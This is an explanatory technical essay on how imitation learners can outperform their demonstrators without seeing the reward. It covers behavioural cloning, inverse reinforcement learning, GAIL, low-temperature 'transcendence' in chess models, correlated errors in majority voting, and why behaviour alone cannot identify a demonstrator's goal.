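# Learning to outperform demonstrations when the reward is unknown

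## Imitation, hidden rewards and what counts as outperforming the expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. In an early example, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), a program received two minutes of recorded driving on a simulated highway, without being told what the driver was trying to achieve. The simulated car was always faster than the traffic around it, so the driver had to change lanes, and sometimes leave the road, to avoid a crash. One of the researchers drove in five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and keeping to the right lane second, while the "nasty" style was to hit as many cars as possible. The program reproduced all five, and from the nasty recording it learned to spend slightly more time in collisions than the driver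 had.

Whether that made it a better driver than its teacher depends on the goal behind the recorded driving. Researchers express such a goal as a reward, a number attached to each situation, but nobody wrote one down in this experiment. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well, because it would have to set the exact trade-off between speed, following distance, lane choice and other factors. Demonstrating the behaviour is easier, but demonstrators make mistakes and work with awkward controls, and a program that copies them faithfully copies the resulting faults too. So it matters whether a learner that never observes the reward can still score higher on it than the people it learned from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, says imitation is not generally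 meant to do this, though it lists a few methods that try.

### The formal setting

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the driving simulator, the state describes where the cars are. Of the five actions, three steer to one of the lanes and two steer off the road to the left or right.

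A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Reinforcement learning means searching by trial and error for a policy with the highest return.

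An imitation learner faces the same process without the reward function. Instead it has demonstrations τ₁, …, τₘ, each a recorded sequence of states and, usually, actions. The true objective, the hidden reward R*, still exists, but the learner never receives it. In most experiments the researchers know R* and use it to score the finished policy. The person or system that produced the demonstrations is called the demonstrator or "expert", a traditional term that doesn't imply great skill. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which introduced the D-REX method, assumes only that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps without success, to maximise R*.

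Many results need one more simplification. Let φ(s) be a list of measured features of a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane and whether it has just hit something, and suppose that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of them, R*(s) = w* · φ(s), with unknown weights w*. A policy's return then depends only on its feature expectations, the average discounted amount of each feature that it produces:

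μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], so that J(π) = w* · μ(π)

In an invented driving example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, right-lane driving and collisions. A careful policy has feature expectations of (8, 0.5) and a bolder one has (9, 2). If the hidden weights are 0.3 and −0.7, the careful policy earns 2.05 and the bolder one 1.3. If the weights are 0.7 and −0.3, the careful policy earns 5.45 and the bolder one 5.7. The learner can measure the feature expectations of both policies, but it can't tell which policy is better without knowing the weights.

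### Three ways to match a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct outputs. In the simplest form, the learner picks, from some class of policies, the one that disagrees with the recorded actions least often, and it needs no practice in the environment. However, a small error can take the clone into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. Foster and colleagues state the usual bound, which is that over an episode of H steps with a total reward of at most R, the clone falls short of the expert by at most about R × H × its error rate. When every step can earn a reward, R equals H, and the shortfall can grow with the square of the episode's length. They also prove that a different training loss, based on the logarithm of the probability that the clone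 gives to the expert's action, reduces this to linear growth for deterministic experts that follow one rule throughout the episode. Both results concern how far the clone falls below the expert. Even a perfect clone would only match the expert, because nothing in its training data marks one recorded action as better than another. Brown and colleagues write in the D-REX paper that, in practice, a clone usually performs at about the demonstrator's average, or slightly above it if the demonstrator's mistakes are close to uniformly random.

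Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward function, and then optimises a policy for that inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng's version proceeds in rounds. It starts with a random policy and finds the weights, of limited size, under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning produces the best policy for those weights, the new policy joins the list, and the next round looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. Once the widest possible margin has fallen to some small number ε, a mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Its return is then within ε of the expert's too, because for hidden weights of size at most 1

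|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

This argument is attractive because it holds even if the algorithm never finds the right weights. But the inequality limits how much better the learner can do than the demonstrations, as well as how much worse. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) describes the limiting case, in which a policy that exactly matches the average features of the demonstrations incurs exactly their average cost, whatever the weights.

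Other forms of IRL rely more on the inferred reward, but they usually choose it so that the demonstrator looks nearly optimal. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, which introduced the T-REX method, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) blame this choice for IRL's failure to improve on poor demonstrators. If the demonstrator is already nearly optimal under the inferred reward, there is little to gain by optimising that reward. Assuming a nearly optimal demonstrator is still typical of the field, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). Dropping the assumption makes the reward harder to infer, since many rewards fit the same demonstrations even when the expert is optimal.

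Adversarial imitation skips the separate stage of reward inference. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, while the policy acts in the environment and learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can only guess, and the learner and expert then have the same occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair. Return is reward weighted by these frequencies, so the two earn equal return under any reward function. Ho and Ermon also prove that a standard form of IRL with unrestricted rewards, followed by reinforcement learning, produces the same match in occupancy. This objective leaves no room to improve on the expert, because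 better behaviour is as distinguishable from the expert's as worse behaviour, and training penalises both. Their experiments score a random policy as 0 and the expert as 1, and GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on most of the harder simulated control tasks.

### Three standards of outperformance

Resemblance and return can come apart. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a case in which a learner can earn the maximum reward without seeing a single demonstration, although no number of demonstrations would let it match the distribution of one particular optimal demonstrator. A claim to have outperformed an expert is a claim about return under R*, and it needs a baseline. The literature uses three:

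- The average test: the learned policy's return exceeds the average return of the recorded demonstrations.
- The best-recording test: its return exceeds that of the single best demonstration.
- The best-expert test: its return exceeds the expected return of the best demonstrator, averaged over everything that demonstrator might do.

The D-REX paper defines the average and best-recording tests. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the best-expert test for generative models trained on the output of many people.

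Suppose that driver A records two drives worth 40 and 60 points, and driver B records two worth 70 and 110. The average demonstration scores 70 and the best scores 110. Suppose also that B, the better driver, would average 90 over a long series of drives. A learned policy with a return of 80 beats the average demonstration, but not the best expert or the best demonstration. A policy with a return of 100 also beats the best expert, but not the best demonstration. Beating the best demonstration is usually the hardest test, because it compares the policy's average with a demonstrator's luckiest attempt, and the best score tends to rise as more drives are recorded. But if B's long-run average were 120 and both recorded drives happened to fall below it, a policy with a return of 115 would beat the best demonstration and not the best expert. With a single demonstrator, beating the average demonstration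 and beating the best expert are nearly the same test, because the average recorded score is an estimate of that demonstrator's expected return.

Real results fall on both sides of these lines. In the D-REX experiments Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a partly trained agent and ran cloning and GAIL on them for comparison. Four of the results, scored on the hidden reward, were these:

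| Task and method | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated runner), cloning | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 |
| Pong, cloning | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Beam Rider (Atari game), GAIL | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,778 |
| Hopper (simulated one-legged robot), GAIL | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,700 |

The Pong clone outscores the average demonstration but not the best one, and so does GAIL on Beam Rider. The Pong result is weak evidence, because the clone's scores had a standard deviation of 9.5, about twice its lead over the average demonstration, and every figure for a learned policy is the best of three training runs. On Hopper, GAIL more than doubled the demonstrator's best score, which is surprising for a method designed to match its demonstrator. Evidently, an imperfect match can score higher than the demonstrator. On the other eight tasks, GAIL stayed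 below the best demonstration.

### Two neighbouring problems

Plenty of agents have beaten their demonstrators with help that a pure imitation learner lacks, such as access to the reward. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) started an agent on recordings of human play in 42 Atari games, then let it practise with rewards supplied by the game. It beat the best human demonstration in only 14 of the 42 games. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. For *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018), three non-expert players each drove for three hours in the racing simulator TORCS. An imitation learner would hope to surpass such drivers, but this method also uses the simulator's true reward. In all these systems, the demonstrations provide a head start,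 and the agent uses the reward to learn which departures from them are improvements.

The other kind of help comes from a person who judges the agent's behaviour while it trains. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines Hester and colleagues' algorithm with a reward model that replaces the game's score and learns from people's choices between clips of play. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues object that this approach uses thousands of queries to people during training and still often performs significantly worse than the demonstrator. They attribute the shortfall to a term in the training loss that pushes the value of the demonstrator's actions above that of every alternative. T-REX also relies on human judgement, since its demonstrations are ranked from worst to best, but the ranking is complete before training starts and nobody supervises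 the agent afterwards. It therefore counts as learning with a hidden reward, though it is a borderline case.

### Where an improvement can come from

Without a reward signal or a human judge, a learner has three possible sources of improvement. The most modest is removing the demonstrator's errors. If a driver usually picks the right action and otherwise errs at random, a policy that always takes the driver's most frequent action in each situation will outscore the driver. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind. The learner does not need to know what the driver wanted, but it cannot correct a mistake that the driver makes most of the time.

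A learner may also infer the demonstrator's goal, which even a clumsy demonstration can reveal. Reinforcement learning can then optimize the inferred reward and outperform every recorded demonstration. This can improve performance much more than removing slips, but it is also much riskier, because the policy ends up relying on the inferred reward in situations with no demonstration to check it against.

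The remaining source is an outside assumption, which researchers add because the demonstrations cannot supply it. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider people who steer a robot arm with a joystick and must switch modes to control different axes, which makes the recorded movements slow and segmented. The researchers assumed that the operator was heading for the right goal and that only the controls got in the way, so they rewarded the robot for progress towards that goal and let it find a quicker route. On a real pick-and-place task, their arm finished in 12 seconds, while a policy trained by imitation took 100. However, the recorded motion does not prove that the joystick caused the delay. If the operator had slowed down on purpose, to keep a full cup from spilling, the same assumption would have trained the robot to move without that care.

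## Improving on experts by averaging out their errors

Taking the most common action in each situation removes a demonstrator's occasional mistakes. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to beat the best of several demonstrators, which they call transcendence.

The theory covers one decision at a time. It assumes k experts who all face the same mix of situations. In each recorded situation, an expert picked uniformly at random chooses the action, which is scored by a hidden reward. The learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it. It achieves transcendence if it passes the best-expert test.

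### From an exact copy to a majority vote

A learner that fits such data perfectly ends up with the average of the experts' policies. Reward averages in the same way:

J(copy) = (1/k) × [ J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(πₖ) ] ≤ the highest J(πᵢ)

If three experts succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, a model that exactly copies an equal mix of them succeeds 50% of the time. An average can't exceed its largest member, so an exact copy never beats the best expert. This is Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*, and it holds for any reward and any set of experts.

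To do better, the learner has to depart from the exact copy. Language models already have a setting for this, called temperature (τ), which controls how much randomness goes into each choice. In its usual form, temperature changes the copied probabilities like this:

π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of π(b | s)^(1/τ) over all actions b)

At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the most common action, or is split equally between actions that tie. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) At very low temperatures the copy therefore always plays the action with the most votes from the experts. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the winning action needs only more votes than any other, not more than half.

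Whether the vote helps depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose that there are seven possible actions and that the experts, taken together, choose the right one 40% of the time. In one case their errors are scattered, with 10% of choices on each of the six wrong actions. In the other, the remaining 60% of choices all fall on the same wrong action. The copy's success rate is then:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
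|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two exact copies do equally well, but lowering the temperature makes one perfect and ruins the other. Proposition 2 states that, in general, sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always taking the most common action earns more reward than the best expert does. The learner can't check this condition from its data, because the data don't show which action is right.

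Zhang and colleagues then prove that the condition holds in two idealised cases. Proposition 3 covers a single expert who picks the best action except when choosing completely at random, and the condition holds however often the expert chooses randomly. With ten actions and a random choice 99% of the time, the expert picks the best action 10.9% of the time and each of the others 9.9%, but the low-temperature copy always picks the best action. The assumption of unlimited data is important here, because telling 10.9% from 9.9% takes thousands of recorded choices in every situation.

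Proposition 4 covers the case of several specialists, each perfect on one part of the task and random on the rest. With five specialists, ten actions and a test spread evenly over the five parts, each specialist succeeds 28% of the time. In any situation, one specialist picks the right action and the other four choose at random, so the right action gets 28% of the combined choices and each wrong one gets 8%. The low-temperature copy again succeeds every time. It can beat every specialist only if the test includes at least two of the five parts, because a specialist is already perfect on its own part.

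Averaging several demonstrators can even correct a mistake that each of them usually makes. Suppose the right response to an obstacle is to brake. One driver brakes 40% of the time and otherwise swerves left, and another brakes 40% of the time and otherwise swerves right. A low-temperature copy of either driver alone never brakes. When the two drivers' choices are pooled equally, braking makes up 40% and each swerve 30%, so a low-temperature copy of both always brakes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a similar pair of experts.

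### The chess experiments

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure skill on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training games came from a database of about a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website. Each network had 50 million parameters. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None received the rules or a view of the board, and a model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game. Each model's rating came from playing 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

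The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93%, so this is a large gain over the best players in the weaker dataset. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. The training data included the result at the end of each game record, but a model predicts each move before it reaches the result, and nothing in training favoured the winner's moves.

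To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games by the weakest model and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1 from the same position. They used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning as the reward. The low temperature raised this estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at critical moments, and that different players blunder in different places.

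Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because its data lacked diversity. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one who does. They tested this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million sampled games. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. As they expected, it was highest in the dataset capped at 1000 and lowest in the one capped at 1500.

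However, entropy measures only how far the choices spread, not whether the most common choice is right. In the seven-action example, the scattered case has a normalised entropy of 0.90 and the shared-error case 0.35. If the 60% had chosen the right action and the 40% the wrong one, the entropy would still be 0.35, but the low-temperature copy would succeed every time. The comparison also rests on three datasets that differ in skill as well as diversity. A simpler explanation is that all three models may have stopped near 1500 because that is about as well as a network of this size can play from text alone. The experiment did not include a model trained on much stronger players, which would help to settle this.

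The researchers also ran two smaller tests. In a simulated classification task, five experts each used a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, lower temperatures improved the scores of several existing language models. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise, but doesn't show that a model outperformed the people who wrote its training data.

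The same effect appeared in an older chess project. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players at one level between 1100 and 1900. Every network played above the level of the players it was trained on. The researchers compare playing against the weakest network to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out.

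The gain may shrink as the demonstrators improve. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess user's blog post, reports results for three of the networks on 20,552 chess puzzles. The networks trained at levels 1100, 1500 and 1900 had performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. Puzzle ratings and game ratings are on different scales, so these figures don't show how far each network stood above or below its demonstrators. But raising the demonstrators' level by 800 points raised the performance rating by only 24, and the cause could again be either the demonstrators or the limits of the network.

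### Selecting and combining knowledge

An imitator can benefit from having many sources in ways other than voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways, "skill selection" and "skill generalisation". They tested all three using a made-up world of facts about fictional people, countries and occupations. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about what they believed. The researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs and then asked it to complete sentences such as "The {relation} of {head} is".

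In the denoising experiment, each false belief replaced the true answer with another of the same type, such as a different country, and each expert's errors were independent of the others'. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. This is a cleaner test than chess because the researchers controlled exactly what each expert knew. The setup also guaranteed the independence that makes voting work.

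Skill selection relies on people writing more about subjects that they know. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 50%. If each of them writes 90% of the material in their own field, an exact copy scores 90%, even at temperature 1. That doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply each example. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy of this kind can beat both only if

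E[ (r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b)) ] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the material on it that comes from that expert, and E averages over the test questions. So the better expert on a question must also tend to write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is always right, the other always wrong and the first writes 90% of everything, the condition holds, but the copy scores 90% and the first expert 100%.

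Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts and strict enough specialisation, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 10% of the facts, or 1% in another version. They present selection as the answer to misconceptions that most laypeople share, which voting would not correct. According to their main description of the experiment, however, false beliefs were generated separately for each expert. The experiment therefore shows that a model can draw on scattered specialists, but it is weaker evidence that a few specialists can outweigh a popular error.

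Skill generalisation covers questions that no expert can answer alone. For example, one expert may know who someone's employer is and another may know where that employer is based, but answering where the person's employer is based takes both facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. It answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Adding varied rewordings of the single facts raised this to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, but they point out that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows each step. They leave out what they call skill discovery. Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert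 couldn't.

### When demonstrators share their mistakes

People who learn from the same books and are drawn into the same traps tend to make the same mistakes. Anderson and colleagues report that when a human chess player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, the Maia networks predict that exact move more than 25% of the time. When they do, a copy that always plays its top prediction makes the blunder too. In one of their examples, the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they are rated about 1500.

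Adding demonstrators doesn't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) treats voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer and who share some background factor S, such as their training. Given S, each is right with probability p(S), independently of the others. As the number of voters grows,

P(the majority is wrong) → P( p(S) < ½ )

The majority vote corrects individual slips, but not the errors that occur when the shared factor S makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. If p(S) is always above one half, the majority still converges on the right answer, though more slowly. By the paper's formula, the vote share of n voters whose votes have a correlation of γ is about as stable as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

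*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured shared errors among 15 language models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The voters were language models rather than human demonstrators, and the vote may still have beaten the average model.

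Majority rule may also be the wrong rule when errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models. Its results suggest that the best threshold for accepting an answer depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. A pure imitator can't adjust the threshold this way because those harms are part of the hidden reward.

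### Situations that only one person has faced

A vote needs several people in the same situation. In chess, this happens in the openings and some endgames, but most positions after about move 15 appear only once in Zhang and colleagues' data. For those positions, the network has to estimate what other players would have done from positions that it represents in a similar way. The researchers found evidence that it can do this when they mapped its internal representations, where positions with similar winning chances often lay close together.

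*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models of the same name, provides better evidence that this kind of estimate works. Its system Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a test set of human games, excluding the first ten moves of each game. So a network can often identify the popular move in a position it has never seen. But it can go wrong when a familiar pattern has an unusual exception. If players nearly always take an undefended pawn, and in one rare position the pawn is bait, the estimated vote will favour taking it.

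### Long tasks

In a game or on a drive, each action also affects later situations, which the theorems about single decisions don't cover. This can make voting more valuable. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, one wrong turn ruins the trip, and drivers choose correctly 90% of the time at each junction, with scattered errors. The drivers complete the route 12% of the time, while a copy that always takes their most common turn completes it every time. But if 60% of drivers take the same wrong turn at one junction, the copy never completes the route, while the drivers still do about 5% of the time.

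The theorems also assume a perfect copy, and over many steps small copying errors can cancel the benefit of the vote. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like steering angles, the errors of simple cloning methods can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning errors grew strongly with task length on simulated walking robots. It suggests that this happens mainly because the learner can't represent the expert's policy, and less because of a shortage of data.

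Even a learner that can represent the right policy may need an impractical amount of data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who follows a good policy but, at each step, makes a random error with probability η. The learner tries to match the good policy without the errors. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning over long episodes does not help, because it keeps the clone close to the expert as recorded, errors included. A recording of H steps contains no errors with probability (1 − η)^H, and after an error the rest of the recording may cover situations that the good policy would never enter. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings must grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2). With an error rate of 20%, that factor is about 15 for a task of 10 steps and nearly 8 billion for one of 100.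 Chess is easier than this worst case, since the moves that follow a mistake are usually still instructive.

The exponential growth disappears if the learner can act and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. The expert's advice is just as noisy as before, but one bad answer no longer spoils everything after it. Sriraman and colleagues tried this on sums of 31 numbers, with the model writing out its intermediate steps. The expert had a 20% chance of an error at each step, and after one error everything else it wrote was random. A model cloned from recordings learned nothing from more than a million examples, while the new method, in which the learner always takes its own most probable action and then asks for advice, reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, they made a teacher model so random that it scored 0%, and one version of their method still trained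 a smaller student to solve some of the problems. This is a clear case of a learner outperforming its teacher, rather than of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the student is the more capable model. But the method requires an expert who stays available to answer questions, so a fixed set of demonstrations isn't enough.

The learner also needs a way to tell the expert's intentions from the errors. When it doesn't know the error rate η, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the good policy always picks one particular action in each situation, and that no single action receives more than a fraction ρ of the errors. Their guarantee then requires η(1 + ρ) < 1. This is the same as 1 − η > ηρ, which means that the right action must be more common than any single error. In the seven-action example with scattered errors, η is 0.6 and ρ is one sixth, so η(1 + ρ) is 0.7 and the guarantee holds.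 With one shared error, ρ is 1 and η(1 + ρ) is 1.2, so the guarantee no longer applies. Asking the expert more questions wouldn't help in that case, because an expert who intends one action and slips to another 60% of the time chooses each action exactly as often as one who intends the second and slips to the first 40% of the time.

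## Why demonstrations do not settle what the expert wanted

A learner that knew the expert's goal could tell which actions were mistakes, but it has to infer the goal from those same actions. Suppose that a chess player, in one of thousands of recorded games, moves the queen to a square where a pawn can take it. Nearly everyone would say that the player wanted to win and made a mistake, but the recorded games don't establish that the player wanted to win or that the move was a mistake.

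### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect expert's behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards, as Ng and Russell pointed out when they set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One of these rewards is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same return. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. This gives a definite answer, but nothing guarantees that it is the expert's own reward.

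Later work describes the whole set instead of picking one member. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the feasible reward set. For a task with a fixed number of steps and an optimal expert, it contains every reward of the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] − A_h(s, a)

where h is the step number and s′ is the next state. V can be any number for each state and step, with zero after the last step. A is zero for actions that the expert takes and can be any penalty, including zero, for the others. The only other limit is that rewards stay between −1 and 1. Setting V and A to zero gives the all-zero reward. The free choice of A means that the size of a mistake is unknown: a perfect player never gives the queen away, so the games don't show whether doing so would be a disaster or only slightly worse than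 the best move.

The free choice of V hides what the expert values for its own sake. A related operation, called potential shaping, adds an extra term to a reward that may depend on the next state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 9 while the player has a queen and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.99. The new reward subtracts 0.09 for every move on which the player keeps the queen and 9 for the move that loses it. Discounted back to the start, these penalties always total 9, whether the player loses the queen early or late (a queen still on the board at the end counts as lost then). So a player who cares only about winning will play the same way as one who also receives these penalties.

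This ambiguity is harmless while the task stays the same, because shaping leaves the order of all policies unchanged. It matters when a learner uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards that explain the same behaviour may then lead to different policies. Observing an optimal expert in enough different environments can remove this ambiguity, but an expert's mistakes create another kind that more environments may not remove.

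### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The learner sees only the result, p(R) = π, and has to recover both parts from it. The recorded chess games are compatible with at least five explanations:

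| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves | What a learner pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with some blunders | Win more often and keep the queen |
| To lose | As a sensible but fallible player would who had the opposite goal | Lose as quickly as possible |
| To make exactly the recorded moves | By taking the highest immediate reward | Repeat the games, lost queen included |
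| To avoid exactly the recorded moves | By taking the lowest immediate reward | Make any moves except the recorded ones |
| Nothing | By making the recorded moves whatever the goal | Anything at all |

The most troubling case is the chess player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so it treats every goal as its opposite. Two reversals cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same moves as (p, R). On this account, the player wants to lose but usually chooses moves that help them win, and giving away the queen was a rare move that served their goal.

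Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, and the proof of this general theorem takes one line, since a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy will fit. Watching more games wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows what the player would do in every position. Hearing the player groan after losing the queen wouldn't help either, because the groan is more behaviour, and all five explanations can account for it. The potential loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for any policy a learner adopts, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best return is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward.

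### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the inference

Results of this type often disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations, and "wants to win but sometimes blunders" sounds simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any compatible pair is therefore nearly a program for the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
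2. The last three explanations in the table need the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "reward 1 for the move that the policy makes, and 0 for any other". They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
3. The player who wants to lose differs from the player who wants to win by two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally long.
4. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the shortest ones, because it also has to specify how large a mistake the person makes in each situation.

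The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that a full account of human bias would have to include many such details. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality vary this much, behaviour alone is unlikely to determine them. But the inference fails even without this step, because simplicity doesn't tell us whether the expert wanted to win or lose.

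Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty on running time would count against the player who wants exactly the recorded moves only if that planner had to check every possible move against the policy. A planner that can read the reward's program can skip this check, and the player who wants nothing doesn't need it. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity excludes the last three explanations, but not mixtures of them, and it admits the player who wants to lose whenever it admits the player who wants to win. The result does depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation already.

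A more promising reply is to examine the player's reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in either case, but someone who could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted. They would still have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

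People still recognise each other's blunders, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. The argument therefore shows only that a learner needs some assumption of this kind, not that goals are unknowable. For example, assuming that people who sit down to play chess usually want to win would be enough to dismiss the explanation that a player wants to lose.

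### Doing better than the expert needs a theory of mistakes

These puzzles become unavoidable when the learner tries to outperform the expert. They don't matter if it only has to match the expert, because every explanation in the table predicts the same moves. Paul Christiano makes this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

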